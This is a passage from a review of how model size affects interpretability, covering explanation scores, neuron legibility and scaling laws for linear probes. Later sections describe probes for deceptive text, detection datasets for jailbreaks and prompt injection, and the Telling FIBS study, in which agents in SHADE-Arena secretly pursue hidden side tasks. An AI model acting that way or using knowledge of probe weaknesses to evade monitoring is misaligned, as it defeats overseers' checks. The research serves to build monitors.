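Even a clear difference between Pythia and Apertus would not establish an effect of size. Apertus has about 50 times as many parameters, but it also comes from a different family, had different training data and has been tuned to follow instructions. Its dictionary has four times as many latents. Both dictionaries average 160 active latents, which is one for every 5 dimensions in Pythia but one for every 26 in Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues also had to sample 2,000 latents from Apertus, compared with 300 from Pythia, to find about 250 that fired often enough to score, so the Apertus results describe an unusually active minority. With only one model of each size, any of these differences could produce the same pattern as a difference in size. Van der Ben and colleagues used two sizes to check that their main finding was not limited to one, rather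 than to measure a trend.

The averages don't show which model is easier to explain either. In the corpus experiment with the Pile, Apertus scored higher on detection (0.694 against 0.655) but lower on simulation (0.532 against 0.705). In the explainer experiment, with the same corpus and Gemini Flash as the explainer, Apertus scored lower on detection as well (0.617 against 0.643).

### High scores on random networks

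Explanation scores can agree across repeated measurements and still measure the wrong thing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores depend on anything the subject model has learned. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions used the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either with or without the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token). Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 latents from each dictionary.

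In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the random networks overlapped with those of the trained model. A control that used the trained model, but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared, scored close to chance. The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on each token having a consistent representation, which is the case even in a random network.

Descriptions of latents in the random networks could be accurate. One latent in an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "papers", and the explainer correctly identified the word. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a dictionary can give that word its own latent, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as latents responded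 to more varied wording, but stayed low in random networks. Some latents in trained models fired on many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores rose with model size in random networks as well as trained ones, so a rise with size doesn't show that larger models learn clearer features. They suggest that the scores rose because the dictionaries had 64 latents per dimension, which made them wider in larger models. The latents in wider dictionaries may be more specific and activate on text that is easier to tell apart from random text. The gap in scores between trained and random networks also narrowed in larger models, whereas Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores separated trained from random weights well in a one-layer model. The score may therefore be a weaker sign of learned structure in larger models.

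Explanation scores also failed to detect a poor dictionary. Heap and colleagues trained a dictionary on Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and only four latents active at a time. It reconstructed activations much worse than the usual dictionary, but its explanation scores were similar.

Explanation scores can still help researchers choose which latents to examine within one model. Heap and colleagues studied only Pythia, and they do not claim that dictionaries for trained models capture nothing more than those for random networks. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that were stable across seeds had higher detection scores than unstable ones and were 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy using only the latents' descriptions. Comparing scores across model sizes, however, requires a random network of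 each size as a baseline.

### Scoring without written explanations

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the explainer described it badly. To separate these possibilities, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested latents without descriptions. In their main test, *intruder detection*, a person or language model sees five excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

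Paulo and Belrose tried intruder detection on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They served as the human judges and picked the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each latent had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.50 for detection scores. Part of this advantage comes from Claude doing the same task as the human judges.

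A faster test in the same paper uses a model of only 22 million parameters to check whether activating excerpts resemble each other more than they resemble other text. Its scores were close to chance except for the strongest activations, and they correlated at only 0.48 with people's accuracy on the intruder test.

Intruder detection avoids noise from the explainer and the wording of descriptions, but its scores still depend on the excerpts and the scorer. Llama 3.1 8B picked the intruder only 27% of the time on the same latents, so a weak scorer would make an interpretable dictionary look meaningless. The test would probably also give high scores to random networks, because a latent that fires on one word makes the intruder easy to spot. Paulo and Belrose tested only one model size, so their results don't show how accuracy changes with scale.

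### Stronger explainers and fair comparisons

Puri and colleagues had several explainers describe latents in the same Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and used the same scorer for all of them.

| Explainer | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Suppose one study had used the 8-billion-parameter Llama to explain a small subject model, and a later study had used GPT-4o to explain a larger one. Purity could rise by 0.07 even if the larger model were no easier to understand. Interpretability research is prone to this error because researchers tend to adopt larger subject models and better explainers at the same time. Other improvements to the pipeline can also raise scores. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61.

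The gains from stronger explainers seem to level off. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as human ones. Scores also depend on which model does the scoring, since the same descriptions received higher simulation scores with Claude as the scorer than with Llama.

Wider dictionaries raise some explanation scores and lower others. Paulo and colleagues found higher scores on tests such as fuzzing and detection, but Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the width rose from 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Text that activates a narrow latent is easy to tell apart from random text, but writing new text that activates it takes a very precise description. Since larger subject models usually get wider dictionaries, the choice of score could affect whether they look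 easier or harder to explain.

A fair test of size would therefore use several models from one family, with the same corpus, prompts, explainer and scorer. The dictionaries would need the same design, enough training data and the same relative depth in each model. As with absorption, researchers would have to vary width and the number of active latents within each model. They would also need to compare latents that fire about equally often, repeat the draws, and report the noise as well as the ICC. Heap and colleagues came closest, with one family, one explainer and random baselines, but they repeated the measurements with different seeds only for the smallest model.

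When the explainer is kept fixed, larger subject models' scores will fall if they represent ideas that the explainer can't recognise or put into words, even if their latents are clear. Researchers could check for this by repeating the comparison with a stronger explainer. If the larger models' scores rise more than the smaller ones', the original explainer was partly responsible for their lower scores.

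## Are individual neurons easier to understand in larger networks?

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, expected networks to get harder to understand as they improved, and then easier again. The low point in interpretability became known as the valley of confused abstractions. In his view, a weak model cannot express the right abstractions, so it relies on a mixture of bad heuristics that is more complicated than the right answer, while a stronger model can learn abstractions that people recognise. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* lists other possible causes of this pattern. Models might overfit less when the dataset is harder, or larger models might store fewer features in superposition because they have more neurons.

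Neurons are a natural place to look for this pattern because a finished model has only one set of them, whereas training a dictionary twice can give two different sets of latents. Researchers still have to work out what each neuron does, and most of the dispute is about how to do that.

### The first tests found no benefit from size

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understood individual units in nine image-recognition models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. A unit is a neuron, or a channel that applies one filter across the whole image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to pick which of two new images activated it more. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units.

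With real photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Training models on 400 million images instead of one million did not improve participants' accuracy overall.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead took them from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy dropped sharply in both models they retested. Units that people understood well in the easier test were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder one. The study is limited evidence about scale because its models span only a 13-fold range of sizes and their architectures change along with size.

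OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) was an influential early study of neurons in language models. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, then predicted the neurons' activations from the descriptions. The descriptions of just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or higher. The method worked worse when the model being explained was larger, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the drop in scores as steep. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

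Some of the difficulty came from the model that wrote the descriptions. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human ones, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote them. The few high scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

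Atkinson and Feucht report that, in one layer studied by the same project, neurons had an average score of 0.147, while directions that the researchers had optimised to be explainable averaged 0.718. The comparison favours the directions because they were optimised for that score, but results like this helped push the field away from neurons and towards dictionaries.

### Shared neurons grow cleaner but make up a smaller share

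Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested the effect of size more directly, using language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran two independently trained models of similar size on the same 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons *Rosetta neurons* if each is the other's closest match.

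The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. With an exponent of 0.6, the largest model would have about ten times as many Rosetta neurons as the smallest, but their share of all neurons would be a fifth as large. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend with size.

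Dravid and colleagues measured a neuron's selectivity by comparing the direction it adds to the residual stream with the direction for each vocabulary token. A selective neuron matches a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. In Pythia, average selectivity rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron's top 20 images showed a single coherent feature. The proportion judged coherent rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

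Some of the Rosetta neurons are very precise. The researchers used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A neuron that also fired on JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09, barely above random selection.

They explain the pattern as the result of a limited budget. Suppose a network has *N* neurons and more features than that, and the feature of rank *r* has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with β above 1. Let $s_r$ measure how far one neuron is dominated by that feature rather than by others mixed in with it. The network then solves

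$$\text{maximise } \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features up to a cutoff rank $r_0$, and zero beyond it. The total isolation grows as $r_0^{\beta}$, so the cutoff grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$. Values of β between about 1.4 and 2 reproduce the measured exponents. As *N* grows, the features inside the cutoff get cleaner, while a long tail of less important ones stays mixed.

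If the model is right, larger networks contain more neurons that are easy to understand, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. The selectivity measure may exaggerate the contrast, though. A neuron that represents an abstract idea and acts through later layers need not promote any particular token, so it could score near zero and still have a clear meaning.

### The argument that neurons were legible all along

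The budget model assumes superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata, rejects that assumption. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started the OpenAI project on GPT-2, presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Its main claim is that most neurons in modern networks are understandable and that early studies misread the evidence for superposition.

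The vision experiments started with InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons were generally easy to interpret in versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a large version had separate neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against a valley of confused abstractions, at least over that range, although it relies on researchers' own judgement of the neurons rather than a prediction test like Zimmermann's.

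In language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a *pole*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Some poles also respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something close to what it already detects, and then something close to that. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This differs from superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons combines unrelated features simply because they don't interfere, and many other combinations would have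 worked about as well.

It can be hard to tell the two apart by looking only at the trained neuron, because people can find a link between almost any two concepts after the fact. Following the neuron through training is a stricter test, since the intermediate steps have to appear in order. Cammarata did this for the hardest-to-interpret neurons in an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture and found that they gradually came to respond to neighbouring concepts.

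The essay also reinterprets a vision circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, originally thought it stored the car feature for later neurons to read back out, but now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

### Tests of sparsity and descriptions

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

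They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing strong activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

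The simulation and text-writing tests are harder to pass than the test behind the 95% figure, because a description that is too broad can still separate activating passages from random text, as with the "under someone's belt" latent. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons compute. This control is important because a method that found a single clear function for an arbitrary mixture of neurons would provide little evidence about whether neurons are special.

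*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) looks at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

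In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

Other groups had already found that neurons compare well with learned dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Many transcoder latents were close copies of single neurons. The rest varied between training seeds but included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented.

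### What counts as one job?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on where the auditor sets the thresholds. Weak activations usually broaden a neuron's apparent meaning. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. In the small sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted.

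The 2.9% result supports the idea that weak activations hardly affect the output, which makes it easier to defend restricting the analysis to strong ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. But people's understanding of vision units had already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile. The models and methods differ, so neurons in Qwen may not behave the same way, but a description has to stay accurate well below a neuron's strongest activations to cover those that have most of the effect.

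Counting poles separately also makes neurons look less polysemantic. If a neuron's positive activations mean one thing and its negative ones something unrelated, the audit counts two poles with one meaning each, while the 2023 studies would have counted one polysemantic neuron. The new count is reasonable because anyone monitoring the neuron can see the sign of its activation, but it isn't comparable with the old one.

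Researchers can agree about a neuron's behaviour and still disagree about how to classify it. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) split each neuron's activations into several semantic modes and refined the descriptions over several rounds. The refined descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in one pass. The approach resembles Goodfire's, but Liu and colleagues present the modes as evidence of widespread polysemanticity. The "John" neuron could likewise be said to have two jobs, based on its inputs, or one, based on its output. For someone trying to detect discussion of password cracking, the two inputs matter more than the single output.

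The answer can also depend on which text researchers sample. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training). Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate surprising behaviour, so it matters most that a description holds on unusual prompts, and one that fits ordinary text may not.

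### More neurons to read in larger models

Even if every neuron had a clear description, someone would still have to read the descriptions of all the neurons that mattered. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many of the most active neurons had to be kept on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

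The share of neurons needed per token fell with model size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
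| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A fixed rise in loss probably understates the growth. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the same change in output means far more structure has been destroyed in a stronger model, because a small part of its circuits may be enough for most common predictions. The loss-recovered score for dictionaries has the same problem. If 1.7 nats of loss are unavoidable for any model, a 2.9% rise in loss is about 7% of the avoidable loss for a model at 3.0 nats, but about 13% for one at 2.2.

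inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's figures apply to other models. The model Goodfire tested has a shared expert that processes every token, and the 7.8% of neurons kept did not include it. With the shared expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all of them together brings the share needed down to 12%.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are, since each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This result may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

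A network's knowledge of a fact can also be spread across many neurons, even when individual neurons are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. These neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

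### Superposition outside the neurons

Even if individual neurons were easy to understand, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do.

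Even if every neuron in a model represented exactly one feature, interference could still affect the many dictionaries and probes that read the residual stream. The neurons that write to the residual stream far outnumber its dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be perpendicular.

### Size, architecture or better tools?

Cammarata contrasts the 90% figure with two results from 2023. The OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric. The newer subject model is much larger, but it also has a different architecture, and researchers studied it with better tools and a different definition of success.

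The clearest evidence is for architecture, because the InceptionV1 experiment changed it without changing the model's size or data. OpenAI also found that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores. This evidence comes from vision models and an older kind of language model, so it does not show how much architecture contributed to the Qwen results.

Better tools also make neurons easier to understand. When Cammarata's team investigated the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated functions, they found that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. A 2023 explainer working from a few excerpts would probably have missed it too.

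There is much less evidence that size itself helps. Cammarata's vision models were understandable at every size, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement with size in theirs. The Rosetta neurons became more selective with size but made up a smaller share of the network. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to run the same agents, thresholds and random-direction baselines on several sizes of one modern family. Running them on GPT-2 too would show how much of the change since 2023 came from the tools. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

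## Do probes read larger models more accurately?

Probes usually read larger models more accurately, at least when the test examples resemble the training ones. Wu and Wei recount early evidence from the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, where linear probes for place and time worked better on the larger models.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on 25 models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 67 datasets. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets in Pythia-14M, the weakest model, and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, the strongest. Parameter count was the best predictor of a model's success rate.

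*Caught in the Act* (2025) also found a strong correlation between model size and the accuracy of probes for deceptive text. Some of that gain may come from clearer examples, because larger models were better at deceiving when asked to. The study counted 79.2% of the responses from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 66.5% from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The researchers also repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy soon collapsed in models below 3 billion parameters, but larger models had tens to hundreds of usable directions. Width alone could explain part of this increase, because larger models have wider activations, which give a probe more ways to separate a limited set of examples. With so many usable directions, two equally accurate probes on a large model may read different ones.

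### Why minimal pairs matter

Wu and Wei ran the most systematic comparison. They first tried 26 public safety datasets and found most of them too easy or too small. On 14 of them, they could test a classifier that used only the words and short phrases in each example and no language model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On seven of these 14, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 with only 32 labels. If the wording alone predicts the label, a probe can do well on a model of any size, so the dataset reveals little about how larger models differ.

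They therefore built six datasets from *minimal pairs*, which are two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label.

| Task | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement, such as "United States Army" or "United States Marine Corps" |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's claim is true; the assistant agrees either way |
| Policy violation | The policy clause shown alongside the same content |
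| General harm | A few words of a request, such as printing "twenty pound" notes or "stage money" notes |
| Jailbreak | The same kind of request, inside text that pushes the model to comply |
| Prompt injection | The same kind of request, inside data that an agent reads, such as an email |

In the truth dataset, each false answer is the true answer for some other subject, so a probe can rarely infer the label from the answer alone. The test statements also use relations, such as marriage, that do not appear in training, so a probe that had only learned which military branch goes with which name would fail.

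Minimal pairs reduce these shortcuts but don't remove them all. A text classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, one of the truth test relations, because a person's given name often resembles their full name. In the general-harm dataset, far more pairs had the word "never" only on the harmful side than only on the harmless side, and edits roughly halved that imbalance.

### How error falls with size

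Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models (models that have not been further trained to act as assistants) from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3. They used two probe designs. The *last-token probe* is a linear classifier that reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. The *all-layer probe*, which Anthropic researchers developed for detecting jailbreaks, reads every layer, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score.

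With a million labels, the probe error *E*, or 1 − AUROC, followed a power law:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, *A* is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls. For the all-layer probe on truth in Qwen2.5, *A* is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86. The largest of the seven Qwen2.5 models is 147 times the size of the smallest, and each model's error is within 0.012 of the curve.

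The law has no minimum error. When Wu and Wei fitted other formulas that allowed one, the minimum was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth. Probes therefore show no sign of reaching a limit by 72 billion parameters, but they improve slowly. At this rate, halving the error on truth requires a model about 24 times as large.

### Larger models need fewer labels

A second law describes how the error falls as the number of labels *D* grows:

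$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The floor *E*(*N*) is the error that the size law gives for a model with *N* billion parameters, 0.5 is the error from guessing, and *B* is a constant, 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on truth. The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that remains. It is 1 with no labels and falls to one half when the number of labels is $D = B/\sqrt{N}$. A model four times as large therefore needs half as many labels to close half the gap.

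Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labels and can probe either Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B, which have 7.6 and 72.7 billion parameters.

| | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.096 | 0.058 |
| Share of the distance left to cover | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Predicted error | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The larger model has both a lower error floor and faster learning. Giving the 7B model the larger model's floor alone would lower its error by about 0.02, to 0.30. Giving it the larger model's learning speed alone would lower its error by about 0.11, to 0.21. Whichever change is made first, faster learning accounts for at least 80% of the gap between the models. With a million labels, both probes are close to their floors, so nearly all of the remaining gap of 0.04 comes from the difference in floors.

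The label law smooths out large differences between models. When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, it was 8,177 labels for the 0.5B model and 243 for the 72B model, but higher for the 7B model (2,132) than for the 3B model (975). With these separate values, the predicted errors at 1,000 labels are about 0.37 for the 7B model and 0.14 for the 72B model, a wider gap than the law predicts. Across all 70 combinations of model size and label count, the law's typical deviation was 0.030 and its largest was 0.115.

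Probes learn faster on larger models, probably because those models separate true and false statements more clearly. A smaller probe can't explain the difference, since the all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest, and a classifier with more weights would normally need more labels.

### Differences between tasks, families and probes

Probe error fell as model size increased in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both probe designs, but at very different rates. The table shows the results for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5.

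| Task | α | Labels for an error of 0.10, 3B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.41 | 1,400 | 460 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.41 | 2,800 | 2,100 | 780 |
| Truth | 0.22 | Not reached | 17,000 | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 0.21 | Not reached | 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.19 | 15,000 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.16 | 410,000 | 150,000 | 88,000 |

Error fell most slowly with model size for policy violation on Gemma-4, where α was 0.04 and doubling the model's size removed less than 3% of the error. Noisy labels may have made the policy-violation results less regular, since the labels combine human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models.

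Differences between model families can easily outweigh an effect of size. On truth, doubling the model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but only by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Families also differed at the same size: at 8 billion parameters, the fitted halfway point was about 140 labels for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. By the label law, a Qwen2.5 model would have to be more than 70 times as large to learn as quickly as the Qwen3.5 model.

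Comparing only two sizes is also risky. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair the larger model did slightly worse. The estimate became stable only with about four models spanning a tenfold range of sizes.

The best probe design depended on the number of labels. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the all-layer probe's. The all-layer probe moved ahead at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the others. With a million labels, it led by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. So in the largest models, a weighted sum of one activation did almost as well as the all-layer probe. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network didn't help either.

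A poor choice of layer also added less error in larger models. With 100,000 labels, reading the last layer instead of the best one added 0.084 to the last-token probe's error on the 0.5B model and 0.018 on the 72B model. The error itself fell by roughly the same proportion, so a poor choice of layer still increased it by about the same percentage.

### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei also tested whether results from small models predict those for larger ones. They fitted the size law to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next one. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

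Neighbouring model sizes often have similar errors, which makes this test easier. Assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last gave a prediction within 25% of the measured value in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the law. The law's advantage was clearer over longer jumps in size. When fitted to models of up to 3 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, while assuming no change did so in 23%. These figures are for the largest number of labels. Across all label counts, the law came within 0.02 in only 39% of cases over the same jump.

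### Are the readings also more repeatable?

The study trained each probe with three seeds, each drawing a different sample of labelled examples. Resampling the seeds gave a 90% interval of 0.205 to 0.225 for α on truth in Qwen2.5. The scatter of the seven models around the curve implies a larger uncertainty, with a standard error of 0.02. The choice of labelled examples therefore adds less to the uncertainty in α than differences between models that size does not explain.

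On general harm, the AUROC typically varied across seeds by only 0.0003. This repeatability is good evidence that the downward trend is real. But Wu and Wei use the seeds to put intervals on the constants of their laws, not to test whether the spread between seeds changes with model size. Probes trained with different seeds could also have nearly the same AUROC and still flag different examples.

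The main results cover only dense base models, whereas deployed models have usually been trained further and many are mixtures of experts. Wu and Wei ran smaller tests of both kinds, using the last-token probe on truth. All seven assistant versions of Qwen2.5 had lower errors than their base models, and their errors followed a similar trend with size. A Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active on each token, had an error of 0.044. The family's size law predicts an error of 0.028 from the total parameter count and 0.089 from the active count, so it is unclear which count to use as the model's size.

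### More readable, or better informed?

A truth probe cannot work on facts the model never learned, and larger models learn more facts. Some of the fall in error on truth as models grow may come from learning more facts rather than from a clearer representation of truth. How much a model has learned matters even at a fixed size. During the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error on truth fell from 0.286 at an early checkpoint to 0.111 in the released base model.

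The sycophancy dataset partly controls for knowledge, because it keeps only facts that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct judged correctly in both their true and false versions. The error fell faster with model size on this dataset than on the truth dataset, so greater knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. However, some of the retained facts were probably lucky guesses, because only about one pair in eight passed the filter, fewer than the one in four expected if each version were judged by an independent coin flip.

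A probe that is more accurate on a larger model may still fail to detect the intended property in a new setting. For example, a harm probe may rely partly on words such as "never", which would stop helping it on text written by another person or program. Studies of transfer to new settings, and of whether models represent that they are being tested, do not always find an improvement with model size.

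### Probes on agents of different sizes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes in a setting very different from their training data. They trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly short conversations. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model should know to be false. They then applied the probes to AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent does a task for a user and may also be told to do a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. The score was the difference between the probe's readings on the answers "No" and "Yes".

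The table shows how many steps the best probe for each model caught, counting every step from the start of the side task onwards. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of other steps.

| Model | Total parameters | Steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 14% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 | 122B | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 30B | 23% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 120B | 39% |
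| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 550B | 46% |

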